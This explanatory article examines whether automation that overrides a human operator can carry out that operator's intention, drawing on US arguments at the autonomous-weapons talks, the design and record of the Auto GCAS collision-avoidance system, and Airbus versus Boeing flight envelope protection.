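# Automation that overrides manual control as a way of carrying out human intention

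## What does it mean to say that taking control away can carry out a person's intention?

Automation that overrides manual control blocks, changes or replaces its operator's commands. It exists in fighter aircraft, airliners and, in milder forms, most modern cars. Its defenders hold that overriding a command can sometimes serve the operator better than following it, because people's actions at the controls don't always match what they want. Critics answer that a person who cannot make a machine follow commands has lost control of it, whatever its designers intended.

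In August 2018, government experts met in Geneva to discuss autonomous weapon systems, which select and engage targets without further human input once activated. They met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. In paragraph 11 of its working paper, *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), the United States argued that functions which take control away from operators "can better effect human intentions and avoid accidents". Its example was the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), a US Air Force system that takes over an aircraft about to hit the ground and returns control once the danger has passed.

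When Auto GCAS saves a pilot, it overrides the pilot's stick inputs but presumably produces the outcome the pilot wanted. The US claim depends on distinguishing those inputs from what the pilot wanted.

### The basic terms

A person has *manual control* of a machine when their inputs directly operate it at the moment of action. A driver turning the steering wheel has manual control of a car, but a passenger who told the driver which exit to take does not, even though the car goes where the passenger wanted.

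A *present command* is the input a person is giving now, such as pressing the brake pedal. A *standing intention* is what the person aims at throughout an activity. Someone driving home intends for the whole journey to arrive without hitting anybody, even while thinking about something else. Most present commands are attempts to carry out a standing intention. The exceptions occur when the person is mistaken or disoriented, or when the input isn't deliberate at all, as when an unconscious pilot's hand moves the stick.

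An *override* occurs when a machine blocks, changes or replaces a person's current command. Anti-lock brakes do this in a small way, though few drivers would say the brakes had disobeyed them. When the driver stamps on the pedal, in effect commanding full braking, the system repeatedly eases the pressure so that the wheels keep turning and the driver can still steer.

Engineers more often use "override" to mean a person overruling a machine. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) uses it that way, and its rule that automation must defer to people and follow their directions goes against the US claim. Its warning example is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose software kept pushing the nose down while the pilots fought to stop it. Yet the paper says the purpose of deference is to make the whole system "an extension of the human operator", which is close to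 what the United States says it wants from weapons. The disagreement is about whether a machine must obey the present command to be such an extension.

### Judgement over force and control over the weapon

The US delegation based its claim on a distinction between human judgement over the use of force and human control over the weapon. It imagined an operator who can control every aspect of a weapon system but is "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve the strikes the system recommends. This operator has meaningful control but exercises little or no judgement.

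Operators like this one may already exist. In the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani describe the opening phase of the war in Gaza, when an Israeli system named Lavender generated tens of thousands of potential human targets. They report that operators often spent about twenty seconds on each target before authorising a strike, and frequently did little more than rubber-stamp the recommendation. The field distinguishes between a person who takes part in each decision (*in the loop*), one who can intervene in the machine's decisions (*on the loop*), and one who can do neither after launch (*off the loop*), regardless of whether the person thinks about the decision. By these definitions, the Lavender operators were in the loop.

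The US delegation then argued that, just as control can exist without judgement, people can exercise judgement through automation. It linked two examples with the word "Similarly", but they differ in whether the automation overrides the operator. In the first, automation handles basic tasks, which gives the operator more time to understand the wider situation. This doesn't override the operator, any more than an autopilot overrides the pilot who switches it on. The second example is Auto GCAS, which acts against what the pilot is doing. Someone could accept that people exercise judgement through automation that relieves them of routine work, but reject the claim that they do so through automation that takes control away from them.

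The paragraph also shifts from judgement to intention. Judgement is weighing up a situation, whereas an intention is what a person has settled on, and it can persist when the person isn't weighing anything up. Auto GCAS may well carry out a pilot's intention while the pilot is exercising no judgement. The example therefore supports the claim about intention, but it supports a claim about judgement only if somebody did the judging earlier, when designing the system or deciding to use it. According to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Israel's delegate took this view at the September 2026 meeting, saying that people might exercise judgement through system design, operational parameters, mission planning and the decision to activate.

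Opponents of autonomous weapons also appeal to judgment, but reach the opposite conclusion. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, 2016) argues that humans should decide on the use of force because they have "prudential judgment", the ability to apply broad principles and past experience to particular situations. The objection is that a designer working years ahead can foresee a type of situation but has not seen the particular one in which the machine acts.

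The meaning of "control" is no more settled. At a 2020 seminar in Rio de Janeiro, whose proceedings the Brazilian foundation FUNAG published, Merel Ekelhof of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research asked what control is for, what it is over, and who exercises it. Delegates have used the term for control over a weapon, each attack, the targeting process and the final decision to use force. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which favours tighter rules than the United States does, told the September 2026 session that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly. The Committee, like the United States, therefore distinguishes control over the machine from control over its effects.

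The dispute over "control" and "judgement" continues. Mako and Al-Thani report that the US delegation rejected the term "human control" in March 2026 and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), the report that the expert group adopted in September affirms that compliance with international law requires both human control and human judgement.

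### Interrupting, limiting and launching

The American phrase about functions that "take control away" is broad enough to cover three quite different arrangements.

Auto GCAS *interrupts* the pilot, replacing the pilot's command for a short while and then returning control. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) compares many collision avoidance systems to a supervisor that leaves the pilot alone while flight is safe and steps in when it is not. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) describes the same division of labour and adds that Auto GCAS contains no machine learning. Engineers can inspect the rules it follows.

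Flight envelope protection is software that limits a pilot's control by keeping the aircraft within set bounds of speed, attitude, load and angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air). The pilot keeps flying the aircraft, but if they pull the stick all the way back, it climbs only as steeply as the software permits. Similarly, a lorry driver with a speed limiter still controls the speed, up to a set maximum. The US paper does not mention flight envelope protection, although it is an obvious case of software taking some control away from a pilot.

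Finally, many weapons accept no manual input after launch. The US delegation named the Javelin missile, which homes in on a target a soldier has identified, and the High-speed Anti-Radiation Missile, which senses targets of a programmed category and guides itself to them. It also cited the Phalanx, a close-in defence system whose autonomous functions help it target incoming missiles faster and more accurately than a human gunner could. The delegation argued that people using these weapons can decide when, where and how to use force without constantly controlling the weapon manually.

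"Taking control away" is an odd description of a homing missile, because a soldier who launches a Javelin gives no commands in mid-flight for the missile to override. Nobody steers a bullet after firing it either; the new feature is that the projectile does some of the selecting and steering itself. The Phalanx comes closer to replacing human control, since a gunner could in principle do its job, though badly.

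*Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (Sharkey, April 2018), published four months before the US paper, set out levels of control for weapons, adapted from research on how people supervise machines. Levels suggest a single scale from more control to less, and the three arrangements do not fit easily on one because each leaves the person in control of something different. A pilot with Auto GCAS controls the aircraft except during a rescue, a pilot with envelope protection controls it within the boundary, and a soldier with a homing missile controls the decision to fire.

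### The argument in four premises

The US delegation did not set its reasoning out formally. A reconstruction that makes the Auto GCAS example work needs four premises:

1. The person has a standing intention.
2. The person's present command would defeat it.
3. The machine's act serves it.
4. Someone entitled to do so knowingly installed the machine for that purpose.

If all four hold, the machine carries out the person's intention by overriding the command. Suppose a disoriented pilot pushes the stick forward at low altitude. The pilot means to bring the aircraft home, but the push would fly it into the ground. The automatic recovery system keeps the aircraft flying, and the air force installed it, knowing what it does, to prevent such accidents.

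The American claim is only that functions that take control away *can* carry out human intentions better, and one good case is enough to make that true. This leaves open which other cases are similar. The premises are a useful test of that, since any one of them may fail while the rest hold.

The premise of a standing intention is false of a pilot who means to hit the ground, and false when the intention has lapsed by the time the machine acts. The US paper gives a wartime example in which a commander authorises an attack and the weapon strikes the target after the parties have negotiated a cease-fire. The United States counts that as a possible "unintended engagement", its term for force that damages people or objects the operators did not intend to target. US policy therefore requires a weapon to complete its engagement within a timeframe that fits the intentions of commander and operator,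 or else to stop or request further input. The premise is doubtful rather than false when "the person" is several people. The US paper refers to the intentions of "commanders and operators" together, as if these always agreed.

When a pilot's command would defeat the pilot's own intention, whether overriding it serves that intention depends on what would have happened without the machine. If a pilot in a steep dive was about to pull out, the command only looked fatal, and intervening defeats the intention it was supposed to serve. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025) lists premature activation and false alarms during manoeuvres among the problems of such systems, because they disrupt the pilot's work and erode trust. The remedy in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* is to have Auto GCAS act only after the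 point at which a human pilot would have acted. By then, if the estimate of that point is right, the pilot is not going to recover unaided. It is hard to prove that a successful rescue was necessary, because it prevents the crash that would have been the evidence.

The premise needs rewording for a homing missile, because there is no present command that could defeat the person's intention. The reworded premise is that a person operating the weapon manually would have served the intention worse. Evidence that manual aiming would serve it equally well would refute this premise.

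**One premise is that the machine's act serves the person's intention.** This can be false even when the machine works exactly as built, for example if its sensor readings are wrong or if it avoids a hillside by turning into another aircraft. For weapons, the obvious counter-evidence is unintended engagements, and the US paper itself refers to Patriot missile batteries that shot down friendly aircraft. CNA (2018), an American research organisation, proposed that the Geneva talks shift their focus from human control, which it classed as a matter of process, to the outcome, meaning fewer inadvertent engagements. That proposal depends almost entirely on this premise. A single failure would refute the premise for that occasion, but refuting it for a whole system takes a record of failures, compared with how people perform without the system.

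**An entitled and knowing installer.** A gust of wind that lifts an aircraft clear of a ridge serves the pilot's intention but doesn't carry it out, because the gust isn't connected to anyone's decision. The fourth premise supplies that connection. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) calls this kind of control "control-by-design" and distinguishes it from a person's power to override the machine in the moment. For weapons that act without direct human control, *Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes something similar, called advance control directives, which are instructions that a person fixes beforehand as a way of keeping somebody responsible.

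The premise fails if the installers did not understand what the machine would do, installed it for some other purpose, or had no authority to install it. A saboteur's code that happened to save a pilot would not satisfy it either. Whether the installers were "entitled" to install the machine is the hardest part to test. *AI-Driven Human-Autonomy Teaming in Tactical Operations* (2024) describes delegated autonomy as a human operator assigning tasks to a system, which then works independently within specified constraints. A fighter pilot, however, may find Auto GCAS already in the aircraft because the air force put it there. The argument then needs some reason why the air force's decision can count as a way of carrying out the pilot's intention.

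## How does a ground collision avoidance system decide when to take the controls?

Auto GCAS exists to prevent one kind of accident, controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies an undamaged aircraft into the ground. According to Air Force Materiel Command, these accidents destroyed 87 F-16 fighters and killed 69 people between the aircraft's introduction in 1979 and the time Auto GCAS left the laboratory. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes three-quarters of all F-16 pilot deaths to such accidents.

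Engineers tried warnings first. Amy Burns, who managed the programme at the Air Force Research Laboratory, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the F-16 had six warning systems before Auto GCAS, and that the accident rate per flight hour had stayed the same.

### Why a warning is not enough

A warning helps only a pilot who can notice it and respond correctly in time, which an unconscious pilot cannot do. In *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, Thuloweit describes a foreign trainee, call sign Ocho, who blacked out in a hard turn during F-16 training in the United States. Pilots' vision usually narrows first, as blood drains from the head, but Ocho had no such sign. The instructor, flying nearby in a second F-16, called "recover" over the radio several times. Ocho woke to the calls, saw the ground coming up and began to pull, but Auto GCAS had already activated and rolled the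 aircraft upright.

A disoriented pilot can hear a warning and still respond wrongly. In Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*, the aerospace physician Brian Pinkston explains that the inner ear gets used to a steady bank, so a pilot in cloud may stop feeling it. A pilot who believes an upside-down aircraft is upright will respond to a "pull up" alarm by pulling towards the ground.

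A pilot experiencing fixation is awake and knows which way is up but is attending to something else. Popular Science describes an F-22 pilot who lost sight of an opponent in a practice dogfight and unintentionally put the nose down towards the Pacific while searching for the other aircraft. A pilot in that state might notice an alarm, but it has to compete for attention with everything else in the cockpit.

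Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014), in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, cite earlier work showing that even a pilot who understands the situation needs at least 2 seconds to begin a proper recovery reliably. In flight tests, however, pilots regarded a recovery as premature if it started more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which it would work. A warning early enough to be useful therefore seems too early to the pilot. Pilots who get many such warnings learn to ignore them or switch them off. Niedober and colleagues conclude that no warning system can be free of nuisance warnings, and that the remedy is to automate the recovery, which removes the pilot's reaction time.

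This reasoning is strongest for fighters, whose pilots dive at the ground on purpose. An airliner rarely has reason to fly fast and low towards a hillside, so an early warning is unlikely to interfere with what its crew is trying to do. Niedober and colleagues credit terrain warnings with a significant reduction in this type of accident across aviation, though they think the benefits have levelled off.

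### From the terrain map to the pull-up

Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital map of terrain heights. In flight, satellite and inertial navigation locate the aircraft on the map. The software then draws a profile of the highest ground ahead and calculates the path the aircraft would follow if an automatic recovery began now. The autopilot takes over only when that path touches the profile, so the pilot keeps the controls until then, however steep the dive.

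The calculation has to concern the recovery, because an aircraft can be past saving well before it hits anything. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a survey of controllers that step in to keep a machine safe, makes the point with a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't crashed, but no braking will now stop it in time. The survey accordingly defines the safe states as those from which a known backup manoeuvre would avoid a collision at every later moment:

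C_S = { x : φ(t; x) ∈ C_A for all t ≥ 0 }

Here *x* is the machine's present state, including its position and speed. C_A is the set of states in which it has not hit anything, and φ(t; x) is the state it would reach after *t* seconds of the backup manoeuvre. For a car heading straight at a wall at speed *v*, with distance *d* left and maximum braking *a*, the condition reduces to v² ≤ 2ad. The controller must act before the machine leaves C_S. For Auto GCAS, the backup manoeuvre is the automatic pull-up, and the terrain profile replaces the wall.

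When the system takes over, it first rolls the aircraft abruptly until it is upright with its wings level. The roll must come first because lift acts at right angles to the wings, so pulling hard while inverted would drive the aircraft into the ground. The autopilot then pulls up at about 5 g, so the wings produce about five times the lift needed for level flight. Fighters need only this manoeuvre because they have the power to climb steeply. According to the FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which describes open-source versions of the technology, slower aircraft climb less well but turn more tightly. Their systems therefore choose between a straight climb and climbing turns to the left or right.

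A conscious pilot can help with the recovery. Burns said that the first pilot Auto GCAS saved pulled 7 g, so the aircraft recovered at a higher altitude than it would have with the system alone.

The autopilot holds the pull-up until the aircraft is certain to clear the terrain, then returns control. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* calls a system "latched" if it keeps control until a release condition is met, and "unlatched" if it gives it up as soon as the machine is back in a safe state. Auto GCAS appears to be latched, but its release condition depends on the terrain, not the pilot's health. A pilot who is still unconscious gets the controls back, and the system would have to act again if the aircraft entered another dive. Auto GCAS serves the pilot's intention to get home by preventing one imminent crash.

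The F-35's ground collision avoidance system prompts the pilot to act and takes over if the pilot does not respond, according to Host in *Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS into F-35As*. The F-22's system uses the same recovery manoeuvres but does not scan the terrain. Instead, the pilot sets a minimum altitude, which the software treats as the ground.

### Why avoiding the crash ranks last

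The designers gave Auto GCAS three requirements in order of priority, which Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, set out as follows:

1. Do no harm. The system must not hurt the pilot or damage the aircraft.
2. Do not impede. It must not interfere with the mission.
3. Avoid collision.

The system ranks preventing crashes last among its requirements, but the order matters only when the requirements conflict. This happens when the system's information is doubtful or the danger is uncertain. Suppose the software cannot confirm which way up the aircraft is. A pull-up might save the pilot, or it might fly a safe aircraft into the ground. The FAA VAIL Project explains that, under the first requirement, the system disables itself in this case. As a result, some pilots could die who would have survived if the system had pulled up.

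The second requirement, non-interference, matters in practice because pilots switch off a system that keeps interrupting them, and it then can't prevent crashes. The FAA VAIL Project adds that an unneeded pull-up can itself distract or disorient a pilot. Ranking non-interference above collision avoidance may therefore prevent more collisions than the reverse, particularly because low flying is common and imminent crashes are rare.

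Causing a crash is also morally worse than failing to prevent one, because it kills somebody who would have lived without Auto GCAS. A pilot whom the system fails to save is no worse off than in an aircraft without it, but only if pilots fly as they would without the system. Some of the test pilots later questioned that assumption.

The designers ranked avoiding interference with the pilot above avoiding collisions, so the system replaces the pilot's command only when there is very strong evidence that the command would defeat the pilot's own intention.

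### How test pilots set the trigger

"Do not impede" is hard to build into software without a definition of impeding. The development team worked on one in flight tests that began in 1997, using an experimental F-16 and with Sweden as a partner. Pilots dived at terrain from various angles, pulled out manually when they reached their own comfort threshold, and then rated their anxiety at the moment they had started to pull. The ratings helped the researchers identify recoveries that pilots had begun sooner or later than intended, which would otherwise have distorted the results.

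Earlier work had measured nuisance by distance from the ground. The team measured it by time, and defined a *nuisance budget* as the interval between the point at which pilots stop regarding a recovery as a nuisance and the last point at which a maximum-performance recovery still clears the ground. In the tests, it was about 1.5 seconds. Niedober and colleagues count this time back from the last possible recovery, which comes before the impact, so Burns was speaking more loosely when he told Air & Space Forces Magazine that pilots did not want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds "from impact".

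Pilots also found a recovery acceptable only if it was aggressive, using a large share of the aircraft's manoeuvring ability, as well as timely. A gentle pull-up has to start earlier, so it takes control from a pilot who still has time to spare. *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* expresses a similar idea mathematically. One of its conditions is that at least one control input must reach its maximum permitted value before the aircraft's closest approach to the ground, since a recovery that never needs full control could have started later.

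Because aggressiveness is separated from timing, the same time criterion applies to all aircraft once the calculation accounts for how sharply each one can pull up. Niedober and colleagues report that a single equation approximates this criterion.

The 1.5 seconds also limited the errors the engineers could tolerate. Terrain maps are imperfect, navigation drifts, and no model predicts a pull-up exactly, so the software starts the recovery a little early. If the allowances for these errors added up to more than 1.5 seconds, pilots would find the system a nuisance, but if they were too small, the aircraft might not clear the ground. Burns said her team designed Auto GCAS to activate with 0.25 to 0.8 seconds of available reaction time left, which is too little for a pilot to recover unaided.

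The trigger thus rests on the judgement of pilots who were conscious, informed and able to say when the danger of flying into the ground became uncomfortable. This makes Auto GCAS a better example for the US delegation than if engineers had picked an altitude they thought prudent. However, the pilots the system later rescued were not the ones who made that judgement. Pilots differ in how close to the ground they like to get, so a more cautious pilot might have wanted to be rescued sooner. Niedober and colleagues count it as an advantage that automation takes those differences out of the decision.

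Niedober and colleagues describe the automatic recovery as "an extension of what a pilot would do" when terrain is a threat and time is short. The recovery is the same wings-level pull-up that the Air Force teaches its pilots, but the description fits the timing less well, because the system is designed to wait longer than a pilot would.

### A worked example

The following is a simplified illustration with round numbers. An aircraft is flying at 200 m/s (720 km/h) in a 30-degree dive, with its wings already level. In a 5-g pull-up, roughly 1 g goes to offsetting gravity, which leaves about 4 g to bend the flight path upwards. The radius of the curve is

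r = v² / 4g = 200² / (4 × 9.81) ≈ 1,020 m

and the height lost in turning from a 30-degree dive to level flight is

r × (1 − cos 30°) ≈ 137 m.

The aircraft will hit the ground if its pull-up starts below 137 m. It is descending at 200 × sin 30° = 100 m/s, so it drops 150 m during an assumed budget of 1.5 seconds, which begins at 287 m. The table adds the 2 seconds a pilot needs to react to a warning and the activation times Burns gave.

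| Event | Time before the last possible pull-up | Height above ground |
|---|---|---|
| Latest warning that leaves 2 s to react | 2.0 s | 337 m |
| Pilots stop regarding a recovery as a nuisance | 1.5 s | 287 m |
| Automatic recovery begins | 0.8–0.25 s | 217–162 m |
| Last possible pull-up | 0 s | 137 m |

The warning has to sound 50 m above the point where pilots would accept an intervention, but the automatic recovery can start well below it.

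A fixed altitude makes a poor trigger because steeper dives need more height for recovery. In a 60-degree dive at the same speed, the pull-up loses about 510 m, and the system has to act at about 770 m. A trigger set at 287 m would be far too late. Raising it to 770 m would fix that, but would interrupt the pilot in the 30-degree dive more than six seconds before the last possible pull-up.

The example ignores the roll to wings level and the time it takes for the g to build up. The aircraft loses roughly 100 m of height for every second these take in the 30-degree dive, so a real recovery would have to start higher. The example also treats the speed and the turning radius as constant.

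### What the test pilots trusted, and how it might change their flying

Lyons and colleagues studied whether pilots would accept a system that takes control of the aircraft from them. They surveyed 15 experimental test pilots from Edwards Air Force Base in California, then interviewed each for 20 minutes to an hour and looked for common themes in the transcripts.

The pilots trusted Auto GCAS mainly because it did not raise false alarms. They did not want automation to interfere with a mission, and became much more accepting once they saw that the system waited to intervene. Watching it work reliably in tests and knowing the pull-up from training also helped. So did a pair of chevrons on the head-up display, the transparent screen in front of the pilot. The chevrons move towards each other as the aircraft approaches a possible collision and meet when the automatic recovery is due, so the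 takeover does not surprise the pilot.

In *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, Koltai, Ho and colleagues asked the pilots in this research project to choose the highest level of automation they would be comfortable with on a ten-point scale. Most chose level 7, at which the computer does the whole job and then tells the human what it did. This is surprising because pilots' training emphasises self-reliance. But some thought Auto GCAS would be good for their colleagues and that they were too competent to need it themselves.

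These findings come from only 15 pilots, all of whom had flown with Auto GCAS. Koltai and colleagues acknowledge that the pilots' involvement in developing the system may have made them more positive about it. The team gathered the data before ordinary squadrons had the system. The study explains why people who know Auto GCAS well came to trust it, but not how a pilot would react on finding it newly installed.

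Auto GCAS is based on the assumption that pilots will fly as they did before they had it. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who trust the system to always save them may fly more aggressively and use it as a combat tool. Koltai and colleagues report that three of the same 15 pilots said Auto GCAS would change how they flew, and one said they had flown lower and more comfortably with it.

The chevrons add to this concern because they also show a pilot how much room is left. Test pilots who evaluate aircraft during development tended to want the display off by default, while those who evaluate them for operational use tended to want it on. One argument for having it on was that it lets pilots pull up themselves before the automation does. Koltai and colleagues proposed a simulator experiment to find out whether pilots who see the chevrons fly lower than those who don't.

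The programme's advocates presented Auto GCAS as an improvement to both safety and combat, because combat equipment often gets money ahead of safety equipment and some decision-makers believed that good pilots do not crash.

If pilots came to rely on the system in this way, the case for ranking collision avoidance last would weaken. A pilot who dives lower because Auto GCAS is there has given up some of the margin that used to protect against error. If the software then disables itself because its data are doubtful, the pilot is less safe than in an aircraft without it. And when a pilot deliberately leaves the pull-up to the machine, the override carries out part of the pilot's plan instead of correcting a mistaken command.

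### The pilot's override

Pilots insisted on having the final say over their aircraft, and the test team at first agreed, so a pilot's input always overrode the automatic recovery in the early experimental F-16. The team later changed its mind, according to a catalogue of aviation developments and hazards by NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre. Mark Skoog of NASA explained that in tests over terrain, even a slight input in the wrong direction could take the aircraft below the minimum altitude. An override lasting 0.3 seconds had lost the aircraft hundreds of feet. The team concluded that giving pilots total authority over the autopilot would leave them less protected, and discussions with F-22 test pilots supported this.

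During a recovery, the system ignores the pilot's roll and yaw inputs but lets the pilot pull up harder, within the aircraft's angle-of-attack limits. To stop the recovery, the pilot can press a paddle switch at the base of the control stick or push the stick with 19 pounds of force (about 85 newtons). Lyons and colleagues add that pilots can turn Auto GCAS on or off during operations.

The team decided that small stick movements should no longer take priority over the system, because in the last second before impact they are more likely to come from confusion or reflex than from a considered decision. A pilot can still take back control, but only by doing something that is difficult to do by accident.

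This does not always separate confusion from intention. A disoriented pilot who is convinced that the aircraft is climbing may push the stick hard enough to cancel the recovery. The designers could have blocked that input too, but they accepted some loss of protection so that pilots would have more ways to stop a recovery that had started in error.

The off switch also affects whether Auto GCAS, which the Air Force chose to install, can count as carrying out the *pilot's* intention. A pilot who knows what the system does and leaves it on when they could turn it off has in some sense accepted it, even without having asked for it. But the less free pilots are to turn it off, for example if their squadron expects them to keep it on, the less their leaving it on shows about what they want.

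### How many pilots it has saved

The latest count, from 2 December 2026, is at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s saved by Auto GCAS since it entered service. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) attributes it to Tal Galaor, head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, who was announcing that Israel's F-16s would get the system. Lockheed Martin's *Saving the Good Guys with Auto GCAS Technology* gives the same numbers and starts the count in late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, probably from an earlier count.

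The laboratory also states that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of these accidents. Lyons and colleagues describe that figure as a design goal based on historical crashes, so it should not be read as an observed success rate. A fall in the number of crashes would be better evidence. Fabara (2012), in *Keeping the warfighter safe*, reports that the Air Force had 34 such F-16 accidents between 1992 and 2004, or between two and three a year. The FAA VAIL Project says that the F-16 system has gone more than eight years without one. Only part of the F-16 fleet had Auto GCAS during that time, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but the difference is consistent with the saves.

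The record will grow as more aircraft get the system. The US Navy is about to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

Counting saves is harder for the F-22. Popular Science obtained details of three incidents from the Air Force Safety Center:

- **Gulf of Mexico, December 2016.** A disoriented pilot was descending at 9,400 feet per minute when an alert sounded at 1,540 feet. The pilot recovered without help from the autopilot, at 1,430 feet.
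- **Alaska, June 2020.** A disoriented pilot rolled past the vertical and entered a dive at about 600 miles per hour. Auto GCAS took over at 13,520 feet above sea level and completed the recovery about 2,600 feet above the ground.
- **Pacific, March 2021.** The pilot searching for an opponent was diving at 42 degrees and about 800 miles per hour when Auto GCAS took over at 4,520 feet. The aircraft came within 1,730 feet of the water.

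The Safety Center counts all three as saves, but Lockheed Martin counts only the one in Alaska. Lockheed Martin says it is following guidance from a Defense Department safety office that reviewed the incident reports and interviewed the pilots.

Part of the difficulty is that the F-22's system works differently from the F-16's. The F-16's system activates when a recovery is about to become impossible, so an activation is good evidence that the pilot was going to crash. An activation on an F-22 shows only that the aircraft was about to go below an altitude the pilot had set, perhaps with enough height left for the pilot to notice and pull out. Lockheed Martin also told Popular Science that it had too little data from the F-22's software for the analysis it normally does for F-16s. The Safety Center agrees that the F-22's design leaves more room for interpretation.

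It is debatable whether the 2016 incident counts as a save, because Auto GCAS never took the controls. The Safety Center counts it as one because the pilot was unaware of the danger and, without the alert, would probably have descended below the 1,000-foot floor or hit the water. If so, a warning rescued a disoriented pilot, which earlier warnings had often failed to do. The incident may be evidence that Auto GCAS is useful, but it cannot be evidence that overriding a pilot carries out the pilot's intention, because the system did not override the pilot.

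## Should airliner software be able to refuse a pilot's deliberate command?

A fighter pilot can cancel an Auto GCAS recovery by pushing hard on the stick, but an Airbus pilot who pulls the stick fully back cannot exceed the software's limits, however good the reason. Flight envelope protection also works throughout the flight and applies to an alert pilot's deliberate commands. It is therefore a harder case for the US claim than Auto GCAS, which mostly overrides pilots who are unconscious or confused.

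### From the stick to the tail

In older airliners, cables and hydraulics connect the pilot's control column to the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail that raise or lower the nose. In a fly-by-wire aircraft such as the Airbus A320, the stick sends an electrical signal to computers, which determine how far to move the elevators.

In ordinary flight, the A320's computers treat a backward pull on the stick as a request for a certain load factor, which is lift divided by weight. They calculate the elevator movement needed to produce that load factor at the current speed and command the hydraulic actuators to make it. The same pull can therefore move the elevators different amounts at different speeds.

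The protections change what the computers do with the request. A wing's lift increases with its angle of attack up to a critical angle, beyond which the lift drops and the aircraft stalls. When the A320 passes a threshold below that angle, its computers treat the stick's position as a request for an angle of attack. Pulling the stick fully back then requests the maximum permitted angle, and letting go returns the aircraft to the threshold. The computers also limit the load factor to 2.5 g. These protections apply in full only in "normal law", the aircraft's usual operating mode. After certain failures, the aircraft switches to simpler modes with fewer protections.

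Which limit stops the pilot depends on speed. If *v* is the aircraft's speed and *v*ₛ its stalling speed in level flight, the greatest load factor the wing can produce is

n = (v / vₛ)²

so the wing can reach 2.5 g only above √2.5, or about 1.6, times the stalling speed. Below that speed the angle-of-attack limit takes effect first, and above it the load limit does.

Beyond the critical angle of attack, pulling harder produces less lift, so a pilot who wants to climb loses very little when the software refuses the command. Above 2.5 g, however, the wing could still turn the aircraft upwards more sharply. Refusing that command protects the structure but limits the climb, and a pilot about to hit a mountain might prefer to risk the structure.

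### Why Airbus and Boeing chose differently

The A320 has hard limits, which the pilot cannot exceed in normal operation, while the Boeing 777 has soft limits. According to *Pilot Authority and Aircraft Protections* (Rogers, 1999), a paper for the Air Line Pilots Association, the controls become heavier and warnings alert the pilot as a 777 approaches a limit, but a pilot who pulls hard enough can still stall or overstress the aircraft. The pilot can also turn off the main flight computers with a guarded switch on the overhead panel. Rogers found no similarly quick way to do this in an Airbus.

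The case for hard limits starts with the fact that airline pilots get little practice at violent manoeuvres. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Bubble of Protection* (1999), a typical airline pilot can go a whole career rarely exceeding 1.25 g. With hard limits, a pilot who suddenly needs maximum performance can pull the stick all the way back without worrying about breaking the aircraft or losing control of it.

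According to Rogers, Boeing's reason is that a pilot may sometimes need to go beyond the limit and should be the one to decide. Rogers supports this with a US regulation that makes the pilot in command "the final authority" on the operation of the aircraft. Rogers also mentions unpublished research suggesting that increasing resistance works poorly on a control that moves only a short distance, so Airbus may have had little choice but to take a different approach from Boeing once it had adopted a small sidestick.

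Rogers objects to hard limits mainly because they depend on the designers having foreseen every situation. In 1993, an A320 landed on a wet runway in Warsaw and skimmed along the water. The software could not register the landing until there was weight on both main wheels, so it blocked the crew from using reverse thrust, and the aircraft could not stop on the runway that was left. Similarly, the designers of the F-16's hard limits did not predict a type of deep stall that pilots later encountered. The software did not allow enough control movement to escape the stall, so ejection was the pilot's last option until the designers added a manual override.

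In both cases the pilots wanted the safe landing or recovery that the software was meant to give them, and their commands would have helped. The premise that the present command would defeat the standing intention was false, and the designers could not have known this when they wrote the software.

### The same escape in two aircraft

Suppose a crew descending in cloud gets a terrain warning. In an Airbus, the pilot selects maximum thrust and pulls the stick fully back. The speed brakes, panels on the wings that create drag, retract automatically if they are out. The software then holds the best angle of attack it permits or, at higher speeds, the maximum load it permits.

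In a 777, the pilot selects maximum thrust, retracts the speed brakes by hand, levels the wings and raises the nose to about 20 degrees. A marker on the display shows how far the nose can rise before the aircraft nears a stall. The pilot has to hold the nose close to that marker, which takes some skill. If the aircraft is still going to hit the ground, the pilot can pull through the control column's resistance and use whatever lift the wing has left.

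Rogers's committee had pilots fly simulated escapes in an Airbus A330-200 at Toulouse and a Boeing 777-300 at Seattle. Neither aircraft had a distinct advantage when the pilots made a set input and held it, but when they corrected as they went, they reached their targets faster and more consistently in the Airbus. The 777 could reach higher loads and raise its nose faster, but it did not necessarily lose less height.

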